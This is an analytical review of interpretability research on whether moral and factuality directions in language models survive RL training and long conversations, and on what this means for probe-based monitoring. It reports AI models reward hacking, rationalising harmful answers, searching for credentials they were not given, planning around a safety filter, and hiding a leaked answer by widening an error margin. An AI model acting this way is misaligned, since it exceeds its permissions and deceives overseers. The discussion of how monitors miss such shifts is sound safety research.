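*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on mathematics and on programming problems, then measured 15 aspects of its behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness, social bias and sycophancy.

The measures moved by an average of 1.53 percentage points under RLVR and 4.96 under supervised tuning. Of the 60 combinations of model and measure, RLVR clearly shifted three, all in Llama-3.1-8B, and supervised tuning shifted 18. Supervised tuning improved 28 of the 60 results and worsened 30.

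The supervised runs used a learning rate two to four times as high as the RLVR runs and made more than twice as many updates, so part of the difference between them may come from the size of the steps. The penalty for moving away from the starting model probably explains little of it, because $\beta$ was only 0.005 in the RLVR runs. When Elcock and colleagues added a similar penalty to supervised tuning in two of the models, a $\beta$ of 0.05 reduced the average shift only from 4.68 to 4.26 points, and a $\beta$ of 0.5 reduced it to 2.29. The coefficients aren't strictly comparable, since they balance against different losses, but training on the model's own outputs and taking smaller steps seem better explanations than the penalty.

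To look inside the models, they computed directions for seven concepts: refusal, sycophancy, stereotyping, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems. For each concept, they chose the layer that best separated positive from negative examples and compared the distance between the two class averages before and after training:

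$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\|\mu_+ - \mu_-\|_{\text{after}}}{\|\mu_+ - \mu_-\|_{\text{before}}}$$

RLVR left the ratios close to 1, while supervised tuning reduced several of them, with marked changes for refusal and power-seeking. Across models and checkpoints, the change in distance correlated with the change in behaviour for all seven concepts, with correlations ranging in magnitude from 0.57 for coordination to 0.95 for power-seeking.

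These correlations show that a model's internal representations and its behaviour tend to change together, but it is puzzling that the correlation is positive for refusal and corrigibility and negative for sycophancy and power-seeking. Elcock and colleagues suggest that some directions may encode the absence of a behaviour, but that can't explain the difference, because the distance between two averages is the same whichever class counts as positive. Anyone monitoring a model this way would have to find out separately for each concept whether a greater distance meant better or worse behaviour. The correlations probably depend mostly on the supervised runs, since those changed the most.

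The ratio does not measure changes in direction. In the two-number example used earlier, suppose training moves the harmful average from (2, 0) to (0, 2) and leaves the harmless average at (0, 0). The ratio is 1, but the new direction is perpendicular to the old one and a frozen probe reads 0. If training instead halves all the activations, including their scatter, the ratio falls to 0.5 but a refit probe works as well as before. So RLVR kept the classes about as far apart as before, but the direction between them may have changed.

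Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked how features in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct changed across 13 checkpoints of GRPO training on mathematics. They fitted one sparse autoencoder to activations from all the checkpoints, so that each feature kept the same direction throughout. Only about ten features changed substantially, mostly in the late layers. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, breaks between steps and the marks around formulas. Some of those that weakened responded to the objects and units in the problem.

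When Du and colleagues added the strengthened features to the original model's activations, the share of answers that were both right and correctly formatted rose from 5% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. The share of right answers regardless of format changed much less, so the short run had mainly taught the model to format answers so that the marking program could recognise them. Learning to format answers gives little reason to expect changes in a network's moral concepts. This makes the stability under short RLVR runs less reassuring, because teaching new skills would require different changes to the network. Du and colleagues did not measure moral concepts, and an autoencoder fitted to mathematics problems may not contain any.

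### A direction that turned while the concept stayed readable

In August 2026, *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reported a much larger internal change. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version that someone else had trained by GRPO on school mathematics problems. In each model, Nabi computed the direction between 200 mathematics problems, which require reasoning, and 200 trivia questions, which require recall. The cosine between the two models' directions averaged 0.453 over the 28 layers. It was highest in the earliest layers and fell to 0.17 near the middle of the network. Even so, a probe fitted to the GRPO-trained model separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.00, as did one fitted to the original model.

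The two results are compatible because Nabi fitted a new probe to the trained model, and a turn doesn't affect the accuracy of a refit probe, as in the two-number example. Nabi didn't test the original probe on the trained model, so we don't know how much, if at all, the turn reduces that probe's accuracy.

Nor does the result contradict Elcock and colleagues. A pure rotation lowers Nabi's cosine and leaves their ratio at 1.

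The figure of 0.453 may not be typical of reinforcement learning, since the checkpoint's learning rate, penalty and number of training steps are unknown. In its last layer, the activations for the same question had an average cosine of only 0.49 with the original ones, so the whole representation had moved, and the direction's rotation may have had nothing to do with this concept. Nabi included no unrelated directions for comparison. The perfect AUROC is also less impressive than it looks, because a classifier given only the words of the questions reached 0.991. Some variation in the direction is therefore to be expected. Even within the original model, the difference in means and the weights of a fitted probe had an average cosine of 0.85, although both separated the groups almost perfectly.

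The test shows that a concept can stay fully readable in a model after reinforcement learning even when the direction representing it changes a lot. In OLMo-3, by contrast, the moral subspace barely moved during reinforcement learning. The difference could come from the model's size, the concept, the training settings or earlier training stages, and no experiment has separated these possible causes.

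### Refusal at the end of the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, which gives them more chances to detect a concept and then fail to act on it. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it to every token of the reasoning. In several models that often answered harmful requests, the probe's score rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning and then fell sharply at the last few tokens, which are fixed markers that close the reasoning. When the researchers switched off a small set of attention heads that lowered the score at this point, the success rate of attacks on poorly aligned models fell to below 10%.

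The probe's positive examples were harmful requests that a model refused, and its negative examples came from ordinary conversations, so it can't distinguish recognising harm from preparing to refuse. The high score during the reasoning may reflect only recognition of harm, which would fit Weng and colleagues' finding that reasoning models add little refusal until the answer begins.

The evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning caused the drop. Some of the models with a drop had learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, while Qwen3-Thinking, which was trained with RLVR, showed little or no drop. Yin and colleagues also didn't compare each model with its own earlier version.

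### Reinforcement learning for search

Training can affect how an agent acts as well as what it says. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions using a search engine. The reward depended on the final answer and the format, and all the questions were harmless.

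The trained models scored about as well as the originals on refusing harmful requests, at around 92% for Qwen. They often replaced the request with a harmless search, for example for the consequences of money laundering. But when a short instruction made them search before they could refuse, they produced a series of harmful queries, one for each step of the crime. The safety of the queries fell by up to 68.6% relative to the original Qwen models.

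The likely cause is that training rewards copying the question into the search query, because a search that closely repeats the question tends to find the answer. The model therefore copies harmful questions into its queries too. This requires no change in what the model values, although the result for the user is the same as if its values had changed.

To see how training had changed the models internally, Yang and colleagues computed a direction in their activations at the token that opens a search. For Qwen, this was the average activation on harmful requests with the added instruction, minus the average on the same requests without it, where the model had turned them into harmless searches. By step 200, the trained models' activations under that instruction projected about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful end of the direction as the original models' did. Meanwhile, the searches became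 less safe and the answers to ordinary questions improved.

The label "harmful" may not fit this direction. It is defined as pointing from harmless searches towards harmful ones, so adding it to a model's activations should make searches more harmful. But when Yang and colleagues added twice this direction to the original Qwen model's activations, the safety score for searches rose from 36.1 to 64.5 out of 100, and queries gained phrases such as "legal consequences". Unless the sign changed between the definition and the steering test, the direction may represent recognition that a request is harmful, as the harm direction does in chat models. The movement during training would then be hard to interpret as a growing willingness to do harm.

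### A direction as a training penalty

Yang and colleagues then used the direction to repair the training. They subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a search fell on the harmful side:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda \max(0,\ \hat{h} \cdot \hat{d})$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the activation at the token that opens the search and $\hat{d}$ is the direction, both scaled to length 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 16$, the searches became as safe as they had originally been, and the models lost almost no accuracy on ordinary questions. Training on harmless questions was enough, because about 10% of Qwen's queries and 14% of Llama's fell slightly on the harmful side. When the researchers trained Qwen only on harmful requests, with no reward except the penalty, it stopped searching or searched for the literal word "query".

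The activation $\hat{h}$ in the penalty comes from a frozen copy of the starting model, which reads the text up to the point of the search. The trained model can therefore lower the penalty only by changing what it writes, not by turning its own internal directions. This makes the penalty harder to evade than one based on the model's current activations, which training might push out of the penalised direction while the behaviour stays the same. But it also makes the success limited evidence of persistence. The old direction remained useful for grading text, but the experiment doesn't test whether the trained model still has or uses that direction.

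Yang and colleagues' control experiment is weaker evidence than it appears for their claim that the specific direction matters. In it, a penalty based on a random direction didn't improve safety, but none of the 30,016 training queries fell on the positive side of that direction, so the penalty was always zero and the run was the same as one with no penalty. A better control would shift the random direction's threshold until the penalty applied to as many queries as it did with the real direction. They also tested the repaired models with the same kind of instruction that had exposed the problem, so other ways of prompting harmful searches might still work.

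### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for agents. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which another language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks an agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the new dose. The original Qwen2.5-7B guessed a dose and entered it in the record. After safety training, it asked what the dose should be.

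Plaut trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for safety, then for helpfulness, and measured how much of the gain in safety survived:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

Here $S$ is the model's safety score. A value of 0 means the second stage completely undid the first, and a value of 1 means it undid nothing. The average was 0.84, and individual models and settings ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When safety training came second, it removed nearly all the gains in helpfulness, leaving 4% to 11% on average.

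One explanation Plaut offers is that safe behaviour may already be close to a local optimum for helpfulness, so small changes don't improve it. Another, which he doubts but hasn't ruled out, is that the helpfulness training was ineffective. This deserves some weight, because the safety-trained models had plenty of room to become more helpful and barely did.

This experiment also differs from reinforcement learning on an agent's own attempts. Plaut used preference optimisation on a fixed collection of attempts by 27 models, so the model being trained was never rewarded for a dangerous shortcut it had discovered itself. He also measured only behaviour, so the result can't show whether a harm direction persisted.

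Before this training, the models typically acted at the first opportunity on these tasks without gathering the information they needed, even though their developers had already trained them to be safe in conversation. So even if a value representation survives agentic training intact, it may never have covered the decisions an agent faces.

### What tools do to the harm readout

Two other studies examined models as agents without training them further. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same harmful requests in an ordinary chat and in an agent prompt that also described the model's role and the tools it could call. The refusal rate fell from 58% in the chat to 3% with the agent prompt.

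They fitted a refusal direction on chat requests and tested how well it separated harmful from harmless requests in each format:

| Input | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat with long harmless text added | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Agent prompt with tool descriptions | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same tools, described in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
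| Same format, tool descriptions in nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Most of the drop in AUROC comes from the format of the descriptions. The same information in plain text lowers AUROC much less, while nonsense in the original format lowers it nearly as much as the original descriptions do. A direction refitted on the agent prompts reached an AUROC of 0.834 in Llama, so about half the drop in that model comes from using a direction that no longer fits, and the other half from harmful and harmless requests becoming harder to tell apart.

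Pan and colleagues suggest that training for tool use has taught models to treat this format as a cue to act. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the same model before and after such training. If they are right, agentic training can weaken refusal in one setting while chat tests show nothing wrong, as happened with the search models.

An agent can also do harm without receiving a harmful request. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is supposed only to review an invoice but pays it. Jiao and Anderson distinguished such unsafe tool use from harmful content and computed a direction for each from matched pairs of agent transcripts. In two general-purpose language models, the cosine between the two directions stayed near zero through most layers. Noise can't explain this, because when they computed directions for the same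 kind of harm from separate halves of the pairs, the cosine reached 0.81 in one model and 0.87 in the other.

Three guard models, which are meant to flag unsafe content, did no better than chance when their verdicts were used to rank pairs of examples for unsafe tool use. When the models' activations were used instead, up to 94% of the same pairs were ranked correctly.

The unsafe-tool pairs are quite narrow, though. The two transcripts in a pair are identical except that the unsafe one leaves some information out of the description of the tool the agent calls. The direction might therefore represent acting with a poorly described tool, and an unauthorised payment might be represented along yet another direction. A study by Jiao and Anderson supports this suspicion. They trained a linear probe on six benchmarks of agent safety, and its average score (macro-F1) on new transcripts from those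 benchmarks was 80.7 out of 100. When they left each benchmark out of training in turn and tested on it, the average fell to 62.6. Present models seem unlikely to have a single direction for everything an agent should not do, so showing that the chat-based harm direction survives agentic training would answer only part of the question.

### Rewards that favour breaking the rules

In the experiments described so far, the reward did not depend on moral concepts. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested rewards that conflict with them. They first trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow a written constitution with rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

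Without the constitution training, the share of such requests that received a seriously harmful answer rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. With it, the share reached 60% after 60 steps and was about the same as the other model's after 120. Even when some of the reward depended on following the constitution, the share reached 65% by step 120. The constitution training delayed the harmful behaviour, but the delay was about as long when the constitution contained no rule against harm.

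After reinforcement learning, the constitution-trained models preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The original model, after the same reinforcement learning, did this for only 34% of its harmful answers, and it often treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem. The constitution-trained models still mentioned the rule against harm but applied it to fewer things, which looks like a loss of reference, the fourth sense of persistence. However, Khursheed and colleagues examined written reasoning and not activations, and a model could give such an excuse while its internal harm readout stayed as high as before.

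Rewards can also favour bad behaviour by accident. When tests for a coding task have a loophole, a model can get the reward by cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that learning to cheat during reinforcement learning made a model misaligned well beyond coding. This resembles the emergent misalignment that follows narrow fine-tuning, where Soligo found a shared direction in differently trained models. If the same mechanism is at work, a compact moral representation could make the damage worse, since one flawed reward could change many kinds of behaviour through it. The concept would persist, and would still be readable and even in use, but the model would use it to choose bad actions over good ones.

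### How much reinforcement learning the experiments used

These experiments used little reinforcement learning. The table gives the length of each run and the value-related directions that the researchers measured.

| Study | Parameters | Reinforcement learning | Value-related directions measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elcock and colleagues | 1.7 to 8 billion | 150 to 200 steps | Seven, including refusal and power-seeking |
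| Du and colleagues | 1.5 billion | A short run, then 2,000 more steps | None |
| Nabi | 0.6 billion | Unknown | None |
| Yang and colleagues | 3 to 32 billion | 200 steps | Harmful search |
| Khursheed and colleagues | 20 billion | 60 to 120 steps on harmful requests | None |

In the mathematics runs by Elcock and colleagues, each of the 150 steps used 128 problems and 16 answers per problem. Each run therefore produced 307,200 answers of at most 1,024 tokens, or at most about 315 million tokens. The whole study, including the supervised runs and all the evaluations, took the equivalent of about 2,050 hours on one graphics chip. A cluster of 10,000 chips, which is modest for a leading developer, could do that much work in about 12 minutes. Leading developers publish too little about their reinforcement learning for an exact comparison, but the amount of computing they use must be far larger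 than this study's.

No published experiment seems to have trained one model with steadily increasing amounts of reinforcement learning while tracking its moral directions. The 2,000-step continuation by Du and colleagues comes closest to varying the length of training. The early changes in their experiment were a poor guide to what the model would learn from longer training. About 86% of the strengthening of features in the original run happened in the first 50 steps, but during the continuation the share of correct answers, regardless of format, rose from 30% to 40.8%, a gain in reasoning that had largely not appeared in the original run.

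Longer training also gives a model more chances to find rare strategies. Suppose a model would try a certain way of cheating once in ten million answers. In a run of 307,200 answers, the chance of it trying this at least once is about 3%. In a run a thousand times as long, it would cheat this way about 30 times even if its habits never changed, and each success would make the next more likely. Rewarding such a strategy could be the first thing in training that weakens the link between a moral concept and the model's decisions, and a 200-step experiment would almost certainly end before the strategy appeared.

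## How moral and factual directions change within a single conversation

What a direction represents can also change without any training. A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but its activations at each token depend on all the text up to that point. Most measurements of moral directions described so far used short, standalone texts, so they provide little evidence about what the same directions represent after a long conversation.

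Moral and factual directions need to depend partly on context. "She took the money from the drawer" describes a theft in one story and a woman collecting her wages in another, and a moral direction that scored both the same would be of little use. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether truth probes respond to context as they should, using Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. For example, after the premise that four children are playing in some water, a probe should give a higher score to the claim that the children are wet. The probes generally responded to relevant premises, but their scores often also changed when the researchers substituted an unrelated premise or random characters.

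### Opposite day

In January 2026, Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported much larger changes, including complete reversals. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model, and with sets of yes/no questions in which "yes" was the right answer half the time. They gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer. A logistic regression fitted to these activations, with no conversation before the questions, provided a factuality direction. To measure how well this direction separated right answers from wrong ones on other questions, they used a margin:

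$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

Here $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, $a^+$ is the right answer and $a^-$ is the wrong one. If the right answer scores 3 and the wrong one −3, the question adds 6 to the margin. If the two scores swap, it subtracts 6. A margin near zero would mean that the direction no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, while a strongly negative margin would mean that it still separates them but scores the wrong answers higher.

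The first test conversation has three exchanges. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and two scripted examples follow. In one, the model says that all the Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. By the end of the conversation, the margin on new questions was negative, meaning that false answers lay further towards the "factual" end than true ones. A direction fitted in the same way to ethics questions also reversed. Both directions reversed in Qwen3 14B too, though less clearly, since that model answered only 73% to 78% of the ethics questions correctly even without the conversation.

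### Is the probe reading the expected answer?

One objection to this result is that a probe may have learned to detect the answer the model is supposed to give instead of the ethical one, since the two are the same in an empty context. Such a probe would reverse on opposite day even if the model's representation of ethics had not changed.

Other experiments make this objection plausible. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) tested two smaller models under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions, and Ying and colleagues cite it as showing that probes track the output a model has been told to give. Ying and colleagues ran a similar test, pairing true and false factual statements with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. They counted the true statements as lies because these went against the instruction. On this scoring, the AUROC should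 be near 0 for a probe that tracks literal truth and near 1 for a probe that tracks the expected answer. Probes fitted to ordinary statements, including ethical ones, scored about 0.55, so they apparently tracked neither cleanly.

A probe might also track which answer the model is sticking to. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted a correctness probe to Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions and froze it. When the user asked again, the probe's score rose on wrong answers that the model repeated. It also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model switched to it. But on four other models, this pattern did not hold for questions outside the probe's training data.

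Lampinen and colleagues took the objection seriously and refitted the factuality probe. They added opposite-day versions of the questions to its training data, with labels that still followed the facts. A simple formula shows what this achieves. Suppose the probe's score for an answer is

$$s = a\,t + b\,e$$

where $t$ is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and $e$ is 1 if the context calls for that answer and −1 if it doesn't. In an empty context $t$ and $e$ always agree, so a probe that reads only expectation, with $a = 0$, looks perfect. On opposite day they always disagree, and a probe can sort those answers correctly only if $a$ is greater than $b$.

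The researchers then tested the refitted probe on two longer conversations. One is part of a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The researchers replayed both scripts as if Gemma had produced them, though it had not.

The margin for generic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same. The margin for questions on each conversation's own subject, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, became negative. The reversal appeared in most of the layers where factuality was readable. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

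| Questions | Right answers, empty context | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 12% | 95% | 95% |
| Facts about the model | 90% | 27% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 46% | 36% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |

Some philosophers would dispute the "right" answer to the consciousness questions, which is that the model has no experiences. The reversal is just as clear on the chakras questions, which are less ambiguous.

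Under the formula, a true answer that the conversation discourages should still score $a - b$, which is positive. So a change in the expected answer can't explain the reversal unless these conversations shifted expectations much more than opposite day did. Otherwise, either the model's representation of those facts changed, or the probe partly measures something that the opposite-day examples don't separate from truth, such as agreement with what the model has already said.

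Lampinen and colleagues ran this stricter test only for factuality. They fitted the ethics probe in an empty context and tested it on opposite day, so its reversal may show only that it tracked the expected answer. The evidence that moral directions reverse is therefore considerably weaker than the evidence that factual ones do. A comparable test for ethics would start by refitting the probe with opposite-day examples. Researchers would then replay a conversation in which the assistant gradually comes to defend, say, cheating tenants out of their deposits, and ask it about deposits.

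### A change of role

Lampinen and colleagues think the reversals happen because the representations change to fit the role the model is playing, not because its beliefs change. Several of their results support this. When Gemma took part in the consciousness conversation itself, its representations changed in much the same way as when the researchers replayed the script. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. The researchers also added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the user asks the model to review its answers and the model criticises them. This moved the margin much of the way back, though not above zero.

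Fiction had much less effect than the conversations did. After Gemma's context included a story about a civilisation living inside the sun, written at the user's request, its representations of the relevant facts hardly moved. A story about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious moved them somewhat more. So having strange claims in the context isn't enough to reverse the direction. It seems to matter that the model has apparently made the claims in its own voice.

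Playing a character doesn't always have this effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to speak as 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. They compared false claims the character would have believed, such as that the aether transmits light, with false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. The model took on the character's identity every time. For all 15 characters, the claims the character would have believed scored slightly higher on the truth probe, but still much like other falsehoods. Emergent misalignment, which involves training, had a larger effect. It moved the scores of false claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities about 28% of the way from the average falsehood to the average truth.

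The most likely reason for the difference is that the prompts from Sturgeon and colleagues described a character without discussing the claims themselves. In the chakras conversation, the model had already spent several turns making the kind of claim the researchers then asked about. The two studies also used different models, and nobody seems to have run both procedures on the same model.

Model size may also affect how much directions change. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma than in the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Three models are not enough to establish a trend, and the smallest may be poor at following a long conversation. But if larger models adapt more to context, a direction's meaning could become less stable as models improve, even if training does not change the direction itself.

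### Steering at different points

The same intervention can also have different effects depending on the preceding conversation. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new direction to Gemma's activations just before the answer, to predict whether the right answer was "Yes". In an empty context, pushing the activations along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes". After the chakras conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer "No". After the consciousness conversation, the effect was about the same as in an empty context. So a developer who tested the intervention on short prompts and one long conversation could still get the opposite of the intended effect in another conversation.

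This is the study's only causal evidence, and it concerns a different direction from the one that reversed in the earlier tests. Those tests measured activations after the answer was already in the text, so they can't show whether the reversed direction influences Gemma's output.

### The Assistant Axis

If roles explain these changes, it would help to measure which role a model is playing. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged its activations for each character. The Assistant Axis is the average activation when the model answers as the default assistant, minus the average across the characters. It lies close to the direction along which the characters' average activations differ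 most.

The researchers had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models being tested stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when they helped with coding or writing. They drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in discussions of AI consciousness. One of the conversations that reversed Gemma's factuality direction was also about AI consciousness.

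The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Position on the axis therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on gradual drift. This fits the rapid switching in the scripted argument.

The axis is only loosely related to morality. A model's distance from the Assistant after answering as a character correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it then answered a harmful question. But "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gives more harmful answers, which suggests that leaving the Assistant role makes bad behaviour possible without determining whether it happens.

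Lu and colleagues also tested whether holding a model near the Assistant end changes its behaviour. With $v$ as the axis and $\tau$ as a minimum position, they replaced each activation by

$$h' = h - v\,\min(v \cdot h - \tau,\ 0)$$

which changes nothing when the activation is above the minimum and otherwise raises it to $\tau$. This reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign the model a malicious role by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. They chose the settings partly for their results on these same measures, so the figure is probably somewhat optimistic. None of the three models was a frontier model or had reasoning switched on.

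Nobody has yet directly connected the two lines of work. Lu and colleagues did not track factual or moral directions, and the Gemma study did not measure the Assistant Axis. Replaying the chakras conversation while holding the model near the Assistant end of that axis would show whether the factuality margin still reverses.

The axis may change meaning during a conversation. In a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, *Where is the Mind?* (2026) applied the minimum only while the model was writing. The model's own turns stayed near the Assistant end, but the readings on the user's messages were largely the same as without the intervention. The paper interprets this to mean that the axis describes the user during the user's turns. The result comes from a single conversation, so it is only suggestive, but if it holds, averaging the axis over a whole transcript would mix readings about the model with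 readings about the user.

### Monitoring agents over long runs

A direction can stay stable through training and still change its meaning with context. This matters most for agents that run for hours, because much of their context is their own earlier statements and plans. A developer might fit a probe on short prompts, confirm that it still works after the latest round of training, and then rely on it in long runs, where nobody has tested it.

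Routine checks could easily miss a reversal that affects only some facts. Suppose that, during a run, a monitor tests its factuality probe on 95 general facts and five facts about the agent's current job. If the probe's readings have reversed only for the job facts, it still gets 95% right. Changing its threshold wouldn't fix the five errors, and flipping its sign would make it wrong about the other 95 facts.

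Training a probe on more kinds of context helps somewhat. The probe that Ying and colleagues trained on every kind of example worked even on the statements paired with the instruction to be dishonest. But the refitted probe in the Gemma study was also trained on two kinds of context, and it failed in a third. An agent that works for hours on an unusual task will probably produce contexts missing from the probe's training data.

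The closest evidence from real agents concerns behaviour. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models unrelated questions at different points in long coding sessions, the main one with 9,643 agent steps. A model might say it had no favourite programming language after meaningless filler of the same length, but choose Python after the real session. In these tests, 17 of 23 models drifted from their usual manner by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The drift was often present at the earliest point measured, and compaction (shortening the earlier context to make room) didn't reliably remove it.

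The early drift that Ding and colleagues found seems to conflict with the finding that coding keeps models near the Assistant end, but Lu and colleagues measured activations in short simulated chats, while Ding and colleagues judged answers to personal questions after real work. Text from an unrelated session caused about as much drift as the model's own session, so the cause may be a general shift in style. Admitting to a favourite language is also very different from misjudging harm. The early onset still suggests that a context doesn't have to be hours long to change how a model responds, and that a probe needs testing near the start of an agent's work as well as at the end.

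## Internal evidence from frontier agents

Examining a model's activations requires access to its weights, so nearly all the measurements described so far come from open models, many of them small. Evidence about the most capable agents comes mainly from the companies that train them. Anthropic has published detailed studies of its Claude models, which it trains with reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve tools. It doesn't disclose how much of this training each model receives, but the amount is almost certainly far greater than the few hundred steps in most academic experiments.

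Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's capabilities and safety, contains one of the most detailed studies. In April 2026 Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model, and the company offered it only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It was also Anthropic's best-aligned model by nearly every measure the company had. But early versions sometimes took drastic steps to finish a task, such as deleting files nobody had asked them to delete. Anthropic examined the model's activations when this happened.

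### Tools for examining a frontier model

Most of the tools resemble those that researchers use on open models. Anthropic fitted a sparse autoencoder to one layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. It computed emotion vectors from stories about characters who feel a given emotion, and persona vectors from the activations of models told to adopt different personalities. The activation verbaliser is less familiar. It is a version of the model trained to describe the activation at a single token in a short piece of English text. The verbaliser can invent details, so Anthropic relies on a description only when the same concept keeps appearing, preferably at several tokens.

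Anthropic looked for episodes worth studying by measuring features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress in samples of post-training transcripts. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. A Claude model then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the model being studied was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. Staff read the most worrying of the rest. The published episodes can't show how often a moral concept is active when the model misbehaves, because Anthropic found many of them by looking for active features.

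Anthropic fitted the autoencoder to a version of the model from post-training, so its features, like a refit probe, can show that a concept is readable at that stage but not whether the concept's direction has moved. Anthropic also never trained directly on feature activations, so the model had no direct incentive to hide a concept from these tools. That might change if a developer started to penalise the activations.

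### Wrongdoing features during misconduct

In one episode, a user's task required deleting some files, but a bug had left the model without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. While it considered this plan, a feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic worries that rewarding such an episode could teach the model to do things it represents as wrong, and that this could spread to other behaviour, as in emergent misalignment. But most people would see little wrong with emptying files that somebody wanted deleted. The feature may respond to any workaround, in which case "guilt" is too strong a label.

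The evidence from two other episodes is less clear. When the model searched for login credentials that nobody had given it, features for security risks, unsafe code and persisting after failure were active. Anthropic found evidence that the model represented the search as risky, but no clear evidence that it represented the search as wrong. In the other episode, a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting, and the model planned a way around the block. Features for policy violations and secrecy became active, but the verbaliser described the plan as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that these features tracked the model getting around a check, but don't show that it considered this wrong. A model may therefore represent an action as breaking a rule without representing it as morally wrong.

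In a fourth episode, a user had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. The model ran a search that was accidentally too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted the leaked answer without mentioning the leak, and widened its margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". No worrying features were active during the search. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion followed when the model adjusted the margin. This episode is stronger evidence than the first three because the topic stayed the same throughout, so the features seem to have responded to what the model was doing.

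Transformer's news report on these findings, *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, adds in its full headline that the model "tries to hide it". Anthropic reports only a few rare cases of this, all from earlier versions of the model.

Failures alone also can't show how much influence a moral concept has. Suppose a model has 100,000 opportunities to break a rule, a wrongdoing feature is active every time, and the model breaks the rule only ten times. Someone who reads only those ten cases may conclude that the feature has no influence, although it may have prevented thousands of other violations. Measuring its influence requires changing its activation and seeing what happens.

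### When amplifying a wrongdoing feature prevents the act

In the credential search case, Anthropic steered the model along the "unsafe and risky code" feature. Steering in either direction made the search less common, but for different reasons. Suppressing the feature led the model to work on the task by ordinary means without considering the search. When the feature was amplified, the model often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate steering made the bad behavior more common, and only stronger steering led to refusal.

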